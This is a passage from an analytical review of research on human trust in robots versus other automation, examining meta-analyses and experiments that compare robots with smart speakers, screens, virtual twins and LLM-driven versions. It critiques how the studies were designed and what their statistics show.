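| Robot's performance | 0.34 (0.25 to 0.43) | 5 | 0.71 | 2 |
| Robot's attributes | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15) | 5 | 0.47 (0.28 to 0.65) | 8 |
| Person | 0.09 (0.00 to 0.19) | 7 | −0.02 | 2 |
| Environment | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | 4 | 0.47 (0.23 to 0.71) | 5 |

They concluded that performance has the largest influence on trust in robots. For two groups of equal size, a *d* of 0.71 corresponds to an *r* of about 0.33, so the two figures for performance agree almost exactly. The figures for attributes disagree, because a *d* of 0.47 corresponds to an *r* of about 0.23, which is far outside the interval around 0.03.

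The agreement on performance is weaker evidence than it seems because the experimental figure comes from only two studies. In one, by Tsui, Desai and Yanco, "performance" meant speed, and people trusted slower robots more than faster ones. The other is a dissertation by Ross (2008), *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*. In her main experiment, 330 people watched two video feeds that supposedly came from robots searching an office building after a terrorist attack. For each clip, they said whether it showed a terrorist, a civilian, a bomb or an empty room. Two "teammates" gave advice that was right 75% or 95% of the time, and a picture beside each one showed either a wheeled robot or a human face.

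Ross's experiment used no robot. She had clips filmed in real offices, then added static and lowered the frame rate to make them look like a robot's view. The advice was preset text, and the advisers were decision aids, as her title calls them. The experiment shows that people trust advice more when it is more often right, even if they think it comes from a robot. But we can't tell from this experiment or the study of speed how far trust falls when a robot in the same room drops what it is carrying.

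### Why the two figures for attributes disagree

The correlations and the experiments covered different attributes. In the Army report, Hancock and colleagues list every effect they used. The correlations labelled as attributes mostly concern the robot's personality and anthropomorphism. The 20 experimental effects concern proximity, type of robot, personality and adaptability, and none is labelled anthropomorphism.

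The "attributes" effect of 0.47 is largely an effect of physical presence, which later meta-analyses have treated separately from human-like design. Three studies compared a robot in the room with one that people saw remotely, and their effects average 0.95. The other five average 0.13. Without an experiment by Evers and colleagues in which people trusted a robot more than a human partner, the remaining four average −0.07. These are plain averages of each study's effects, so they don't reproduce the published weighting.

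The correlation of 0.03 is no better as a summary. It pools five studies, four of which have average correlations of 0.12, 0.26, 0.31 and 0.73, while the fifth, Ross's, averages about zero. The plain average of all five is 0.28, and a weighted average falls to 0.03 only if Ross's study gets most of the weight.

Ross gave participants a questionnaire on their own tendency to anthropomorphise and correlated scores on its parts with trust and reliance. If those are the 12 correlations that the Army report lists under anthropomorphism, they describe the participants, not the robots, and belong with the causes related to the person. They would show that people who readily see human traits in things trusted the advice no more than others did. A robot's human-like face could still have a large effect on trust.

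The sign of an effect is also hard to interpret for factors such as nationality and robot type, which, unlike reliability, have no natural order from less to more. In one of the pooled studies, Chinese participants trusted a robot more than Germans did (*d* = 1.70), and in another, Americans trusted one more than Chinese participants did (*d* = 0.29). Both count as positive effects of culture, so the environment's effect of 0.47 partly reflects the size of such gaps, regardless of which group was more trusting. For robot type, positive and negative effects can cancel out. The experiment that favoured the robot over a person counts as positive, while Tsui and colleagues found that people trusted a human operator more than a robot with no visible operator, and those effects count as negative.

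Very little of this evidence concerns the three features that were supposed to set robots apart. No effect in the list compares robots that act nearby with robots that act at a distance, and the effects that concern movement are about speed and are listed under performance. The "attributes" label covers different things in the two columns, so neither 0.03 nor 0.47 is reliable evidence of how much a robot's body matters.

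### Automation studies inside the robot analysis

The analysis excluded decision aids, so it could not test whether people trust robots differently from other automation. It dropped 78 of the 168 articles because they dealt with trust in something other than a robot. Even so, its results are not purely about robots.

One of the five studies behind the performance correlation is *The influence of task load and automation trust on deception detection*, by Biros, Daly and Gunsch (2004). It probably reports the experiment in Daly (2002), *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment*, a master's thesis that Biros supervised, with Gunsch on the committee. Forty Air Force students and cadets directed aircraft against an enemy from a simulated air-control console. Software recommended what to do with each aircraft, and the participants could accept these recommendations or give the orders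 by hand. Half had read that the system had recently been down because of an enemy attack and that its recommendations were now in doubt.

The software is a decision aid, which the rule excludes. Participants rated their trust in "the system's automation", and no robot was involved. A second study in the same pool, by Tenney, Rogers and Pew (1998), is titled *Pilot opinions of cockpit automation issues*. The other three are Ross's dissertation, Looije and colleagues' study of a robotic health assistant for older adults, and Kidd and Breazeal's study of how people perceive a robot.

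| Study | Machine | Correlations | Average *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenney and colleagues | Cockpit automation | 1 | 0.86 |
| Biros and colleagues | Advisory software | 5 | 0.62 |
| Looije and colleagues | Robotic health assistant | 1 | 0.20 |
| Ross | Advice said to come from robots or people | 11 | 0.03 |
| Kidd and Breazeal | Robot | 1 | −0.44 |

The two automation studies have by far the highest correlations. The other three have an unweighted average of −0.07, and no weighting could raise it above 0.20, the largest of the three. The published 0.34 therefore depends on studies of machines that are not robots. Hancock and colleagues report that chance accounts for only about 3% of the spread among the performance correlations, which also suggests that the studies did not measure one common effect.

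The pool happens to contain a small comparison of the kind called for in the 2011 article. Performance appears to affect trust in automation a great deal and trust in robots hardly at all, but this difference is more likely to come from how researchers measured performance than from how much it matters to trust.

Daly measured trust, predictability and dependability with 11 questions on a single form. People who liked the software could rate it highly on all of them, which would produce a strong correlation even if its actual reliability had little effect on trust. If the 2004 article used the same form, its correlation of 0.69 between dependability and trust compares two opinions. Ross measured the effect of actual reliability in an earlier experiment, in which 120 people each received advice from a single automated aid. The aid's reliability varied between groups from 75% to 99%, and its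 correlation with trust ratings was only 0.29. Both studies used software that gave advice, so results can differ this much even when no robot is involved.

When Ross controlled how often the advisers were right in her main experiment, higher reliability raised trust by an average *d* of 0.71. So the near-zero correlations in the robot studies don't show that people ignore a robot's record either.

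### Similar lists of causes

Later meta-analyses pooled studies of trust in automation (Schaefer and colleagues, 2016) and in AI (Kaplan and colleagues, 2021). Hancock, Kessler and colleagues updated the first analysis of robots in *Evolving Trust in Robots* (2021). They found several additional causes with significant effects, and again sorted them into those that belong to the person, the robot and the context. The "comparative" meta-analyses in the paper's subtitle compare the newer analysis of robots with the older one, so they show how the evidence about robots has changed, not how trust in robots compares with trust in autopilots.

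Reliability, communication, culture and the user's personality recur in lists of what affects trust in robots and in automation. This overlap does not by itself show that the two kinds of trust work alike, because the researchers partly built it in. In 2011 they chose their possible causes before they coded any study, partly from the literature on trust in automation, and then searched for articles on robots with terms such as "failure rate", "false alarm" and "automation". A cause that matters only for robots and that nobody had yet thought of was unlikely to make the list.

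The three-part scheme also fits trust between people. In *How and why humans trust*, Hancock, Kessler and colleagues (2023) pooled 338 studies of it under the headings of the person who trusts, the person they trust, and the context. They took many of their search terms from the group's earlier meta-analyses, including those on machines. The scheme can hold almost any influence on almost any kind of trust, so using it for both robots and automation doesn't show that people trust the two in the same way.

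Lists of the factors that affect trust grow when researchers ask new questions. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, review trust in people, automation and AI under the same three headings. They note that early models of trust in automation mainly covered competence and reliability, and that later work on AI added its apparent intentions and the ethics of what it does. So if a list leaves out intentions, the reason may be that people don't care about a machine's intentions or that researchers didn't ask about them.

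Even if complete lists of the causes of trust in robots and in other automated systems were identical, people could still trust one more than the other. The prices of flats and cars both depend on size, age and condition, but flats and cars don't cost the same, and ten years of age doesn't lower both prices equally. A shared list of causes is weak evidence against a difference in kind and no evidence about how much people trust either type of machine.

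### Different averages

Suppose two meta-analyses found that reliability's effect on trust had a *d* of 0.67 for robots and 1.33 for alarms. People who treat both machines identically could still produce these figures, so the difference would not necessarily mean that people care twice as much about an alarm's record.

In a hypothetical example, trust in any machine, on a scale from 0 to 100, rises by half a point for each percentage point of reliability, and scores have a standard deviation of 15. If researchers compare robots that are right 75% and 95% of the time, trust differs by 10 points and *d* is 10 ÷ 15 = 0.67. If others compare alarms that are right 60% and 100% of the time, trust differs by 20 points and *d* is 1.33. The second effect is twice as large because the experimenters chose a range of reliability twice as wide.

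The standard deviation also depends on how much participants resemble one another, so the same 10-point difference gives a *d* of 1.0 among cadets whose scores have a standard deviation of 10, but only 0.5 among members of the public whose scores have a standard deviation of 20. The pools differ in this way, as the military students at Daly's console and the older adults with a health robot illustrate. Different questionnaires can also change the size of an effect.

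Even if *d* matched, people could still trust one kind of machine more than the other. If better reliability raised trust in robots from 30 to 40 and trust in alarms from 70 to 80, the effect would be the same for both, but people would trust the alarms far more.

Correcting for these differences statistically requires studies that combine the characteristics in different ways. If every study of automation tested pilots in cockpits and every study of robots tested students in laboratories, no correction could separate the effect of the machine from the effects of the people and the setting. Pak et al. observe that most research on trust in automation has come from specialised fields such as flight and the military, with particular groups of users.

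Their own experiment examined trust among young adults, military personnel and older adults, in consumer electronics, banking, transport and health. The automation either supplied information or made decisions, and was either more or less reliable. Trust depended on the combination of group, field, type of automation and reliability, so the effect of reliability in one group and field is a poor guide to its effect elsewhere, even among ordinary automated systems. One should therefore expect pooled robot studies and pooled automation studies to give different results whether or not people trust robots differently.

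The pools of robot and automation studies also differ in their stakes, which reviewers have only begun to code. McKenna and colleagues sorted vulnerability into four categories for their meta-analysis of robot studies and tested whether it changed the effects on trust. To compare their results with those for automation, someone would have to code the automation studies the same way.

Pooling studies is much more useful when each one measures trust in both a robot and another machine. The task, participants and questionnaire are then the same for both, so the analyst can calculate the difference in trust within each study and average those differences.

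## Setting robots against other machines on the same task

When people trust a robot more or less than another machine doing the same task, the gap is hard to interpret if one of the two also works better, talks more pleasantly or is more familiar. Most experiments have at least one of these differences.

### Choosing the other machine

What an experiment tests depends on which machine the robot is compared with. Text on a screen lacks a robot's voice, face, movement and bulk, so if people trust the robot more, any of these could be the reason. A smart speaker, such as one of Amazon's Alexa devices, has a voice and stands in the room, which leaves the face, limbs and movement as the main differences. A speaker is also a physical object, although researchers often call it "disembodied", so comparing it with a robot tests whether the kind of body matters. A tablet can talk and display a face,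 but it can't turn towards anyone or hand anything over. Warning systems connect most closely to the older research on automation, but comparing one with a robot is fair only if the robot also does nothing but raise alarms.

To measure the total difference, a researcher should compare the robot with whatever does the job now, even if they are very different. The researcher needs a machine that resembles the robot in everything except the feature being studied to measure the remaining difference.

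The need for a shared task also limits what these experiments can show. Speakers and tablets don't do physical work, so experimenters usually choose tasks that consist of talking or giving advice, such as planning a holiday or solving a crossword, and the robot's body has little or nothing to do. People might respond differently to a robot that lifts them out of bed, and a fair comparison for that robot would be a fixed hoist.

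### What to match

| What to match | What goes wrong if it differs | A way to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | People trust the machine with the easier job | Give both machines the same cases |
| Reliability | A better record looks like an effect of the body | Fix the number of correct answers |
| Error pattern | Early or obvious errors cost one machine more trust | Put the same errors at the same points |
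| Wording | People prefer fuller or kinder answers | Use one script |
| Voice | People prefer the clearer or more natural voice | Use one recording, volume and delay |
| Stakes | People are warier when they have more to lose | Offer the same rewards and risks |
| Novelty | Curiosity or old grievances affect one rating | Allow practice and run several sessions |

Two equally reliable machines can make different errors. Each might answer nine of ten questions correctly, but one might get the first question wrong and the other the last. The kind of mistake matters too, because misreading a surname is less alarming than sending a patient to the wrong ward.

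Novelty is probably the hardest factor to match. Most people have used a phone or a smart speaker, but few have talked to a humanoid robot. An experimenter can use an unfamiliar speaker with a made-up name, but participants will still know what a smart speaker is. Running several sessions helps because a gap in trust that comes only from curiosity should shrink from one session to the next.

### How a voice can look like an effect of the body

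*Using Speech to Reduce Loss of Trust in Humanoid Social Robots* (2022) reports two experiments in which a robot either behaved normally or showed faults. When the robot could speak, trust did not differ significantly between the faulty and fault-free versions (p = 0.179). When it could not speak, people trusted the faulty version significantly less. It is plausible that speech changed the effect of the faults, but one significant result and one non-significant result do not establish this.

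As an invented example, suppose the explanation is right and a hospital compares a talking robot receptionist with a silent check-in screen. People start out trusting every machine at 70 out of 100. A mistake then lowers trust in a talking machine by 5 points and in a silent one by 20, whether the machine is a robot or a screen.

| Trust after one mistake | Talks | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 65 | 50 |
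| Screen | 65 | 50 |

The hospital sees only the talking robot, which scores 65, and the silent screen, which scores 50. It would conclude that people forgive robots more easily, although the whole 15-point gap comes from the voice. Also testing either a talking screen or a silent robot would reveal the mistake. If the robot's error had also been less serious than the screen's, adding both tests would not be enough, because the robots and screens would still have made different errors.

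### Changing only the description

Researchers can match two machines almost perfectly by using a single program and introducing it differently. *Experimental Investigation of Trust in Anthropomorphic Agents as Task Partners* (Maehigashi, Tsumura and Yamada, 2022) reports an online experiment that came close to this. Participants solved 36 problems, either working out two-digit sums or naming the emotion on photographed faces. For each problem, they saw a partner's answer before giving their own. A picture and an introduction presented the partner as an AI, a social robot or a person. The partner got the first 12 problems right, the next 12 wrong and the last 12 right. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 before starting and after every four problems.

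Maehigashi and colleagues recruited 258 people and analysed data from 156, with 26 for each combination of task and partner. People trusted the AI more than the person before the sums began and, with both tasks taken together, during the first 12 answers. Once the errors started, trust in the AI apparently fell further than trust in the person. Ratings of the robot lay between the two, and the researchers concluded that trust in a social robot resembles neither trust in an AI nor trust in a human.

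The data are too limited to support that conclusion. The only significant differences were between the AI and the person, and the robot did not differ significantly from either. The published statistics imply a gap of about *d* = 0.54 between the AI and the person during the first 12 answers. If the robot was exactly halfway between them, it differed from the AI by about 0.27. An 80% chance of detecting a gap that small would require roughly 215 people per partner, and this experiment had 52.

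The experiment's design is stronger than its sample, which was small. The AI and the robot gave the same answers, made the same errors and took the same three seconds to reply, so the comparison covers both how much people trusted each one and how that trust changed after errors. But participants saw only a picture of the robot, so any difference in trust would have come from their expectations of robots rather than from a robot's physical presence. Participants' accuracy did not depend significantly on the type of partner, so there was no sign that they used the robot's answers differently either. The experiment on wait times, which also described a partner as an AI, a robot or a person, had even smaller groups.

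### Robots and smart speakers

*Talking body* (Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues, 2024) varied the body and the voice separately. Each of 785 people watched one three-minute video in which a travel assistant called Otto helped a customer plan a holiday. Otto was either a smart speaker or a humanoid robot, and spoke with an older text-to-speech voice, a newer AI-generated voice, a recorded human voice, or a human voice edited to sound robotic. The script was the same in every video, and the experimenters re-recorded the synthetic voices through the same microphone so that all four voices had similar background noise.

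Thirty-two participants described the edited voice as unclear, weird or unpleasant, so the main analysis excludes it and covers 590 people. Among them, the body made no significant difference to ratings of human-like trust, such as trust in Otto's benevolence (p = 0.85), or technology-like trust, such as trust in its reliability (p = 0.22). The three remaining voices did not differ significantly on either measure, though the difference in technology-like trust was close to significant (p = 0.051).

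The experiment had almost 300 people per body, which makes a small sample a less likely explanation for the non-significant differences. The published statistics imply a difference of about *d* = 0.02 in human-like trust, with a 95% confidence interval within ±0.2. For technology-like trust, the difference is about 0.10 and could be as large as 0.26. Haresamudram and colleagues did not run an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is smaller than a bound fixed in advance. With a bound of 0.2, human-like trust would probably have passed and technology-like trust would not.

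This is the best evidence so far that a robot's body has little effect on the level of trust when everything else is equal. It also counts against a difference in the kind of trust, since people gave the robot no more human-like trust than they gave the speaker. But the viewers had nothing at stake, and Otto never made a mistake. The robot used lights in its eyes and mouth to signal that it was listening or speaking, so the experiment provides little evidence about movement. People even rated the speaker as slightly more human-like than the robot. The two devices were also not equally familiar, since 86% of participants used voice assistants at least sometimes.

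*Seeing eye to eye* (2023) describes a more stressful experiment that had a different result. Participants had to deal with a fire on a simulated offshore energy platform before time ran out. They directed two drones and two wheeled robots through a talking assistant, which was either a Google Home speaker or a Furhat, a robotic head with a projected face. Every participant used both. Both machines spoke with the same synthetic male voice, and a hidden operator chose their lines from the same set of prompts.

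People looked at the robot for longer than at the speaker and performed better with it. They also "potentially" trusted it more, in the paper's wording, though a minority found its face unsettling or distracting. The two conditions were unusually well matched in voice, dialogue and stakes, but only the robot could move its gaze between the participant and the display, which may have shown people where to look. If so, they may have trusted it more because it helped them more. A fairer comparison would use a speaker with a small light that pointed at the display.

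The two experiments concern the level of trust, and their results are compatible. A robot's body may affect trust only under pressure, only when it has an expressive face, or only when people use the machine themselves instead of watching a video. Because the experiments differ in all these ways, they can't show which explanation is right.

Neither experiment examined what happens after a machine fails. *Responsible Personalisation* summarises an experiment by Kontogiorgos and colleagues that did. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between a robot and a smart speaker, but after failures people were more willing to keep using the robot. That does not necessarily mean they trusted it more, since someone may keep using an unreliable robot because it is more entertaining than an unreliable speaker.

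### Games with Alexa and Pepper

*How Embodiment Shapes Trust and Engagement* (Biswas and Murray, 2025) tested 71 people who played rock-paper-scissors against both Alexa and Pepper, a child-sized humanoid robot that speaks and gestures. Trust averaged 4.18 for Pepper (standard deviation 0.67) and 3.87 for Alexa (0.79), a significant difference of about *d* = 0.42. The difference in engagement was twice as large, at about *d* = 0.85.

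The game may have favoured Pepper. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who waits to see the other's choice always wins, so trust depends largely on whether the opponent chose in time. Participants said that Pepper's gestures and expressions made the game seem fairer. *Robots Playing Fair?* (Biswas and Murray, 2025), a companion paper on the same game that also reports 71 participants, likewise attributes the sense of fairness to Pepper's physical actions and cues. A visible gesture may give players a better idea of when the robot chose than a spoken "paper" does. A box that flipped up a card would offer the same reassurance without looking like a robot.

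The result concerns the kind of trust as well as its level, because believing that an opponent doesn't cheat means trusting its integrity. Winning or losing made no significant difference to trust, so it probably doesn't explain Pepper's advantage. However, the products also differed in reputation. Participants had more privacy concerns about Alexa, which relies on a cloud service, and a person can distrust Amazon's handling of recordings for reasons unrelated to whether Alexa has a robot's body.

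In *Who Is The Chameleon?*, Jones, Reed and Camara (2024) used a bluffing game with better control over the words. In each round, every player says a word related to a secret target, but one player, the "chameleon", doesn't know the target and has to guess a word that would sound right. The experimenters recorded the words people used in real games. Then 78 people online ranked the words by how suspicious they seemed, without knowing who had said them. Another 18 people played against Alexa, Pepper and an imitation ChatGPT screen, with words from the recorded games assigned to the machines at random.

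Participants caught Pepper bluffing less often than they caught Alexa, and Jones and colleagues suggest that participants trusted Pepper slightly more, though the differences between the machines were not significant. Before the game, participants rated their trust in ChatGPT highest and their trust in Pepper about level with Alexa. These general ratings may not capture trust in a player's honesty, which is the kind that matters in this game.

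Pepper's voice is another possible explanation, because Jones and colleagues matched the machines' words but not how clearly they spoke. Pepper was so hard to understand that the experimenter often had to repeat its words, and its speech software took 3 to 15 seconds to load. Players who only half hear a word can't easily judge whether it is a bluff.

### Tablets, maps and a warehouse crane

In *People respond better to robots than computer tablets delivering healthcare instructions*, Mann, MacDonald and colleagues (2015) found that people spoke and smiled more towards a robot than towards a tablet, and were more likely to follow its relaxation instructions. People have little reason to refuse to relax for a moment, so this is weak evidence of trust. They might do it out of politeness or because a robot holds their attention better. A stronger test would use an instruction that people have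 some reason to resist, such as to take an unfamiliar pill or cancel a doctor's appointment.

Comparing a physical robot only with a plain display can also mislead, because any difference might come from the robot-like character rather than the physical body. *AI Apology* (2024), a review of research on machines that apologise, describes an experiment in which Pei and colleagues tested a physical robot, a virtual robot and a map interface. Both robots led to higher trust, lower distrust and less physiological stress than the map, and Pei and colleagues reported no direct difference between the two robots. The results suggest that a robot-like character was enough to produce these effects, although the lack of a reported difference does not prove that the two robots were equal.

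Most of these experiments didn't vary reliability, so they can't show whether people give a machine's record less weight when the machine is a robot. *Validating Trust in Human-Robot Interaction Through Virtual Reality* (Rodriguez, Deep and colleagues, 2023) did vary it, in a simulated warehouse where 119 people checked packages. A robotic crane fetched each package, and participants viewed the package through a poor scanner and made a first decision. The crane then sounded an alarm if it classified the contents as wrong, and participants could change their decision. They earned points, and later a bonus, for being quick and correct. One group used a monitor and mouse, and the other wore virtual reality headsets and handled the packages with motion controllers.

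Each participant worked with the crane at 100%, 91%, 75% and 50% reliability. Reliability affected how often people sent packages when the crane raised no alarm and how often they rejected them when it did. The display had no reported effect on either. This is limited evidence that a machine's reliability affects people's decisions as much when they see the machine on a monitor as when they seem to stand beside it.

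Rodriguez and colleagues also counted "deferrals", cases in which people scanned and handled a package in under two seconds and so had presumably just accepted the crane's advice. They conclude that deferrals rose significantly more in virtual reality, but their reported test gives p = 0.07. Speed is also a doubtful measure here, because one group clicked a mouse and the other moved objects by hand. More importantly, both groups worked with the same robotic crane, so the experiment compares two ways of showing a robot. Comparing the robot with another kind of machine would need, for example, a third group that got the same alarms from a fixed scanner.

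### One language model with and without a body

Large language models make it easier to match a robot with a laptop, because the same model can run both. The two machines then have the same knowledge and weaknesses. Their conversations can still differ, because the model generates new answers each time and developers often give it different instructions for each machine.

*Botson* (Abu-raddaha, Bellaire and colleagues, 2026) compared a robot with another machine without matching their voices. Six people worked on a small crossword with help from GPT-4o, both through a small humanoid robot and through the voice version of ChatGPT. They rated the robot's helpfulness at 2.83 out of 5 and ChatGPT's at 4.33. They were also asked which they trusted more to give correct or useful answers, and their average response was exactly neutral.

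The robot's lower helpfulness scores may be due to how it conversed rather than to its having a body. It had a deliberately robotic voice, people had to press a button to start talking to it, and its instructions limited each reply to about 30 words. Participants said the conversation with ChatGPT flowed better, especially because of its more natural voice. Abu-raddaha and colleagues plan to make the robot's conversation smoother, which would allow a fairer test, but six people would still be too few to detect any but a very large difference.

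In *Does Embodiment Still Matter?* (May 2026), Biswas and Murray compared more closely matched machines. They ran the same Llama model and Google text-to-speech software on a Pepper robot and a laptop, and 32 people talked to both. Participants rated Pepper higher on naturalness, engagement, comfort and the flow of conversation. They also rated its answers as more relevant (p = 0.027), although the same model produced the answers on both machines.

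The published summary lists no measure of trust, but the ratings of relevance suggest how a body could affect it. If people judge the same answers to be better when a robot gives them, they may come to believe the robot is more reliable. They would then trust it more for the ordinary reason that they think it performs better, but they would be wrong. Alternatively, Pepper's answers may actually have been better by chance, since the model wrote new ones in every conversation. Independent judges could settle this by rating the transcripts without knowing which machine gave the answers.

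A robot's conversational style can affect how much people trust it. *Trust in Autonomous Human--Robot Collaboration* describes an experiment from March 2026 in which 29 people worked with a small robot called Misty to solve a mystery about a missing laboratory robot. Some worked with a responsive version that offered encouragement, acknowledged frustration and stepped in with help. The others worked with a neutral version that mostly answered questions. In the main analysis of 24 people, the responsive version averaged 67 out of 100 on one trust scale and the neutral version 39. On a second scale, the averages were 77 and 59. Accuracy on the task did not differ significantly.

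The main analysis excluded five sessions in which speech recognition mostly failed. Including them roughly halved the estimated advantage of the responsive version, to about 7 points on each scale, and the range of plausible values now included zero. The robot's style may matter only when its speech recognition works.

The paper acknowledges that it can't separate the effect of the responsive behaviour from that of the robot's body, because no group used a simple chat interface. The body alone can't explain the gap, since both groups had the same robot, but responsiveness might not have worked as well without it. The robot scored 67 when responsive and 39 when neutral. If a chat program had scored the same, the body would have added nothing. If it had scored 57 and 29, the body would have added 10 points in both conditions. If it had scored 45 and 39, most of the benefit of responsiveness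 would have depended on having a body.

On the first scale, the two styles differed by about *d* = 1.3, three times the gap between Pepper and Alexa. This estimate comes from a small pilot and is probably too high. But if a robot was chattier than the program it was compared with, even a fraction of that difference could hide an effect of the robot's body or be mistaken for one. Experimenters therefore need to match the conversations as well as the model, for instance by having both machines speak the same prewritten lines when trust is most likely to change.

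## Testing physical presence: the same robot in the room and on a screen

Movement, human or animal form and action at a distance all need a body. If people trust a robot that rolls up to them more than a program with the same script, the reason may be the robot's movement or simply its presence in the room. Suppose that being in the room adds 10 points to people's trust in a machine, on a 100-point scale, and that movement adds nothing. A rolling robot and a robot bolted to the floor would then both score 10 points higher than a program on a screen. An experimenter who tested only the rolling robot against the program would wrongly attribute the whole difference to movement.

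Presence also affects how much existing research applies to real robots. Many experimenters show people pictures, videos or simulations, which cost less than a robot and can't collide with anyone. The holiday-planning experiment, in which people trusted a humanoid robot and a smart speaker about equally, showed both on video. If people trust a robot differently when it is beside them, that result may not hold when the robot is in the room.

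### Several versions of one robot

These studies usually have a robot follow the same script with every participant, but some people meet it in person and others see a substitute. The substitute may be a live video of the real robot in another room, an animation on a screen, or an animated robot in virtual reality (VR) that appears at full size and within arm's reach. The robot behaves the same way in every version, so it is equally reliable in all of them.

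Like the warehouse experiment with the robotic crane, these experiments only compare ways of showing a robot. Even if people trust both versions equally, they could trust robots differently from alarms or autopilots because of a robot's looks or reputation.

The versions also differ in ways unrelated to the robot. In *Virtual reality check* (Plomin, Schweidler and Oehme, 2023), a wheeled robot called Temi guided 30 people around five paintings in a small gallery. Ten people walked through a real room, ten wore VR headsets, and ten used a gamepad to move through the gallery on a screen. Trust scores on Schaefer's short questionnaire did not differ significantly between the groups, but with ten people in each, the study had a good chance of detecting only a very large difference (about *d* = 1.3).

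Plomin and colleagues also recorded how close people stayed to the robot, as a behavioural sign of trust. On the way to the first painting, people kept an average of 0.74 metres from the real robot, 0.98 metres from the VR robot and 1.98 metres from the robot on the screen. Some people in the screen group were struggling with the controls, so the greater distance may not reflect distrust alone. The six who had never used a gamepad averaged 2.24 metres, compared with 1.58 metres for the other four. By the fifth painting, the differences between the groups were small and no longer significant.

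### Early evidence for presence

Physical presence once seemed to be one of the strongest influences on trust in robots. In the 2011 meta-analysis, it accounted for most of the effect that robots' attributes had in experiments. Kidd and Breazeal reported in 2004 that people found a robot more engaging and credible than an animated character, but the two differed in more than physical presence.

Bainbridge and colleagues came closer to the standard design by using one robot and measuring what people did. Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018) write in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* that participants were willing to throw books in the trash when the robot told them to in person, but not when it gave the instruction by video from another room. In 2015 Li surveyed experiments of this kind and concluded that physically present robots were more persuasive than those on screens, and that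 people saw them more favourably.

But as with the robot that gave relaxation instructions, people may have obeyed out of politeness or because they assumed the experimenters knew what they were doing. Wagner and colleagues describe another experiment in which a robot asked people to let it into a locked dormitory. Fifteen people identified it as a possible bomb threat, and 13 of them let it in anyway. They can hardly have done so because they believed the robot would help them achieve their goals.

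### Pooled comparisons

*Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?* (Esterwood, Guan and colleagues, 2025) pooled 34 studies that compared physical robots with virtual or remote versions. It excluded studies in which the two versions were drastically different robots. It pooled results on anthropomorphism, social presence (the sense that a machine is a real social actor) and engagement (the wish to keep interacting with it), but not on trust.

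The correlation *r* in the table measures how strongly each outcome depended on the version of the robot. *I*² is the share of the variation between studies that chance does not explain. The counts exclude a few outlying studies, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

| Outcome | Studies | Pooled *r* (95% confidence interval) | *I*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | 11 | −0.01 (−0.18 to 0.15) | 64% |
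| Social presence | 9 | −0.12 (−0.41 to 0.16) | 79% |
| Engagement | 9 | −0.19 (−0.41 to 0.04) | 75% |

None of the three effects is significant, and Esterwood and colleagues conclude that virtual robots are viable alternatives for research. That conclusion is reasonable for anthropomorphism, at least on average. For social presence and engagement, the intervals extend to a correlation of 0.41, which is large by the benchmarks that Hancock and colleagues used. Physical presence could therefore have a large effect on these two outcomes, or none.

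The high *I*² values mean that the averages describe few of the individual studies well. Presence may have raised engagement in some and lowered it in others. Esterwood and colleagues found that the variation was not explained by whether studies used screens or VR. The robot's role might explain it. *Responsible Personalisation* cites Deng and colleagues' review of 65 studies, which found that a physical body could improve people's performance on a task, particularly when the robot acted as their superior or subordinate.

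Earlier research has linked all three outcomes to trust, so these results are indirect evidence about it. *Physically Present or Virtually Represented*, a meta-analysis of people's acceptance of robots, provides more direct evidence because it included trust as one of eight components of acceptance. It covers 30 studies with 1,944 participants. The overall correlation between presence and acceptance was 0.07, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.16, which makes even a medium-sized average effect unlikely. The effect on trust was not significant either, and the estimates for the separate components ranged from −0.13 to 0.16. Results again varied between studies more than chance would explain, and neither the type of display nor the field of application accounted for the variation. Social presence was another component, so the two meta-analyses probably share some studies and are not fully independent.

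### A robot arm and its virtual twin

A preregistered study published in March 2026 compared an industrial robot, of the kind that works alongside people, with its virtual twin in VR. In a collaboration game, 61 people worked with the physical robot and 39 with the virtual one. The game, the procedure and the robot's behaviour were the same for both groups. None of the questionnaire ratings, including trust, differed significantly between the groups, though a study of this size could easily miss a small difference.

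People took longer to do the tasks with the physical robot. They may have been more careful around a real arm, or real objects may take longer to handle. Either could be true without a difference in trust. The researchers also gave each participant one of two introductory tutorials, and their effects in one setting only partly reappeared in the other. So even if people trust the physical and on-screen robots equally on average, other influences, such as tutorials, may have different effects with each.

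Most of these experiments lasted a single session. *Responsible Personalisation* describes a longer one by van Maris and colleagues, in which trust did not differ significantly between a robot and its virtual counterpart. However, people tended to trust the robot more in later sessions than in earlier ones. The paper suggests that the robot's body may have gradually increased their trust. Familiarity is a simpler explanation, since people get used to animated characters too. To attribute the increase to the body, one would have to show that trust rose faster with the physical robot than with the virtual one.

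### A robot's advice on whether to kill

The experiments so far put little at stake. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) used a simulated drone mission and reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were. A robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile.

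The robot's opinions were random. It agreed with the participant half the time, regardless of who was right, and participants never learned whether an answer was correct. The robot had also told them that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs.

In the first experiment, 66 people interacted with a life-sized humanoid robot that talked, gestured and moved its face, and another 69 interacted with an animated version projected at the same height. When the robot disagreed, people changed their identification in 58.3% of cases, and their decision about the missile went against their original identification in 61.9%. When it agreed, they almost never changed their answer. Their initial answers were right 72.1% of the time, but accuracy fell to 53.8% after the robot disagreed, because people who are usually right make more errors than they correct when they switch at random.

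Presence made no significant difference to how strongly the robot influenced identifications, missile decisions or confidence. However, the estimate is imprecise: presence could have made the robot's influence on the odds of changing an identification three or four times stronger or weaker, according to the published interval. This is probably partly because people so rarely changed their minds after the robot agreed, which leaves few cases for comparison.

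People rated the physical robot as slightly more intelligent than the projection (4.09 versus 3.86 out of 5, or about *d* = 0.36), and those who rated the robot as more intelligent deferred to it more often. Presence may therefore raise trust a little indirectly, by making a robot seem more capable, but any such effect was too small for this experiment to detect in people's decisions.

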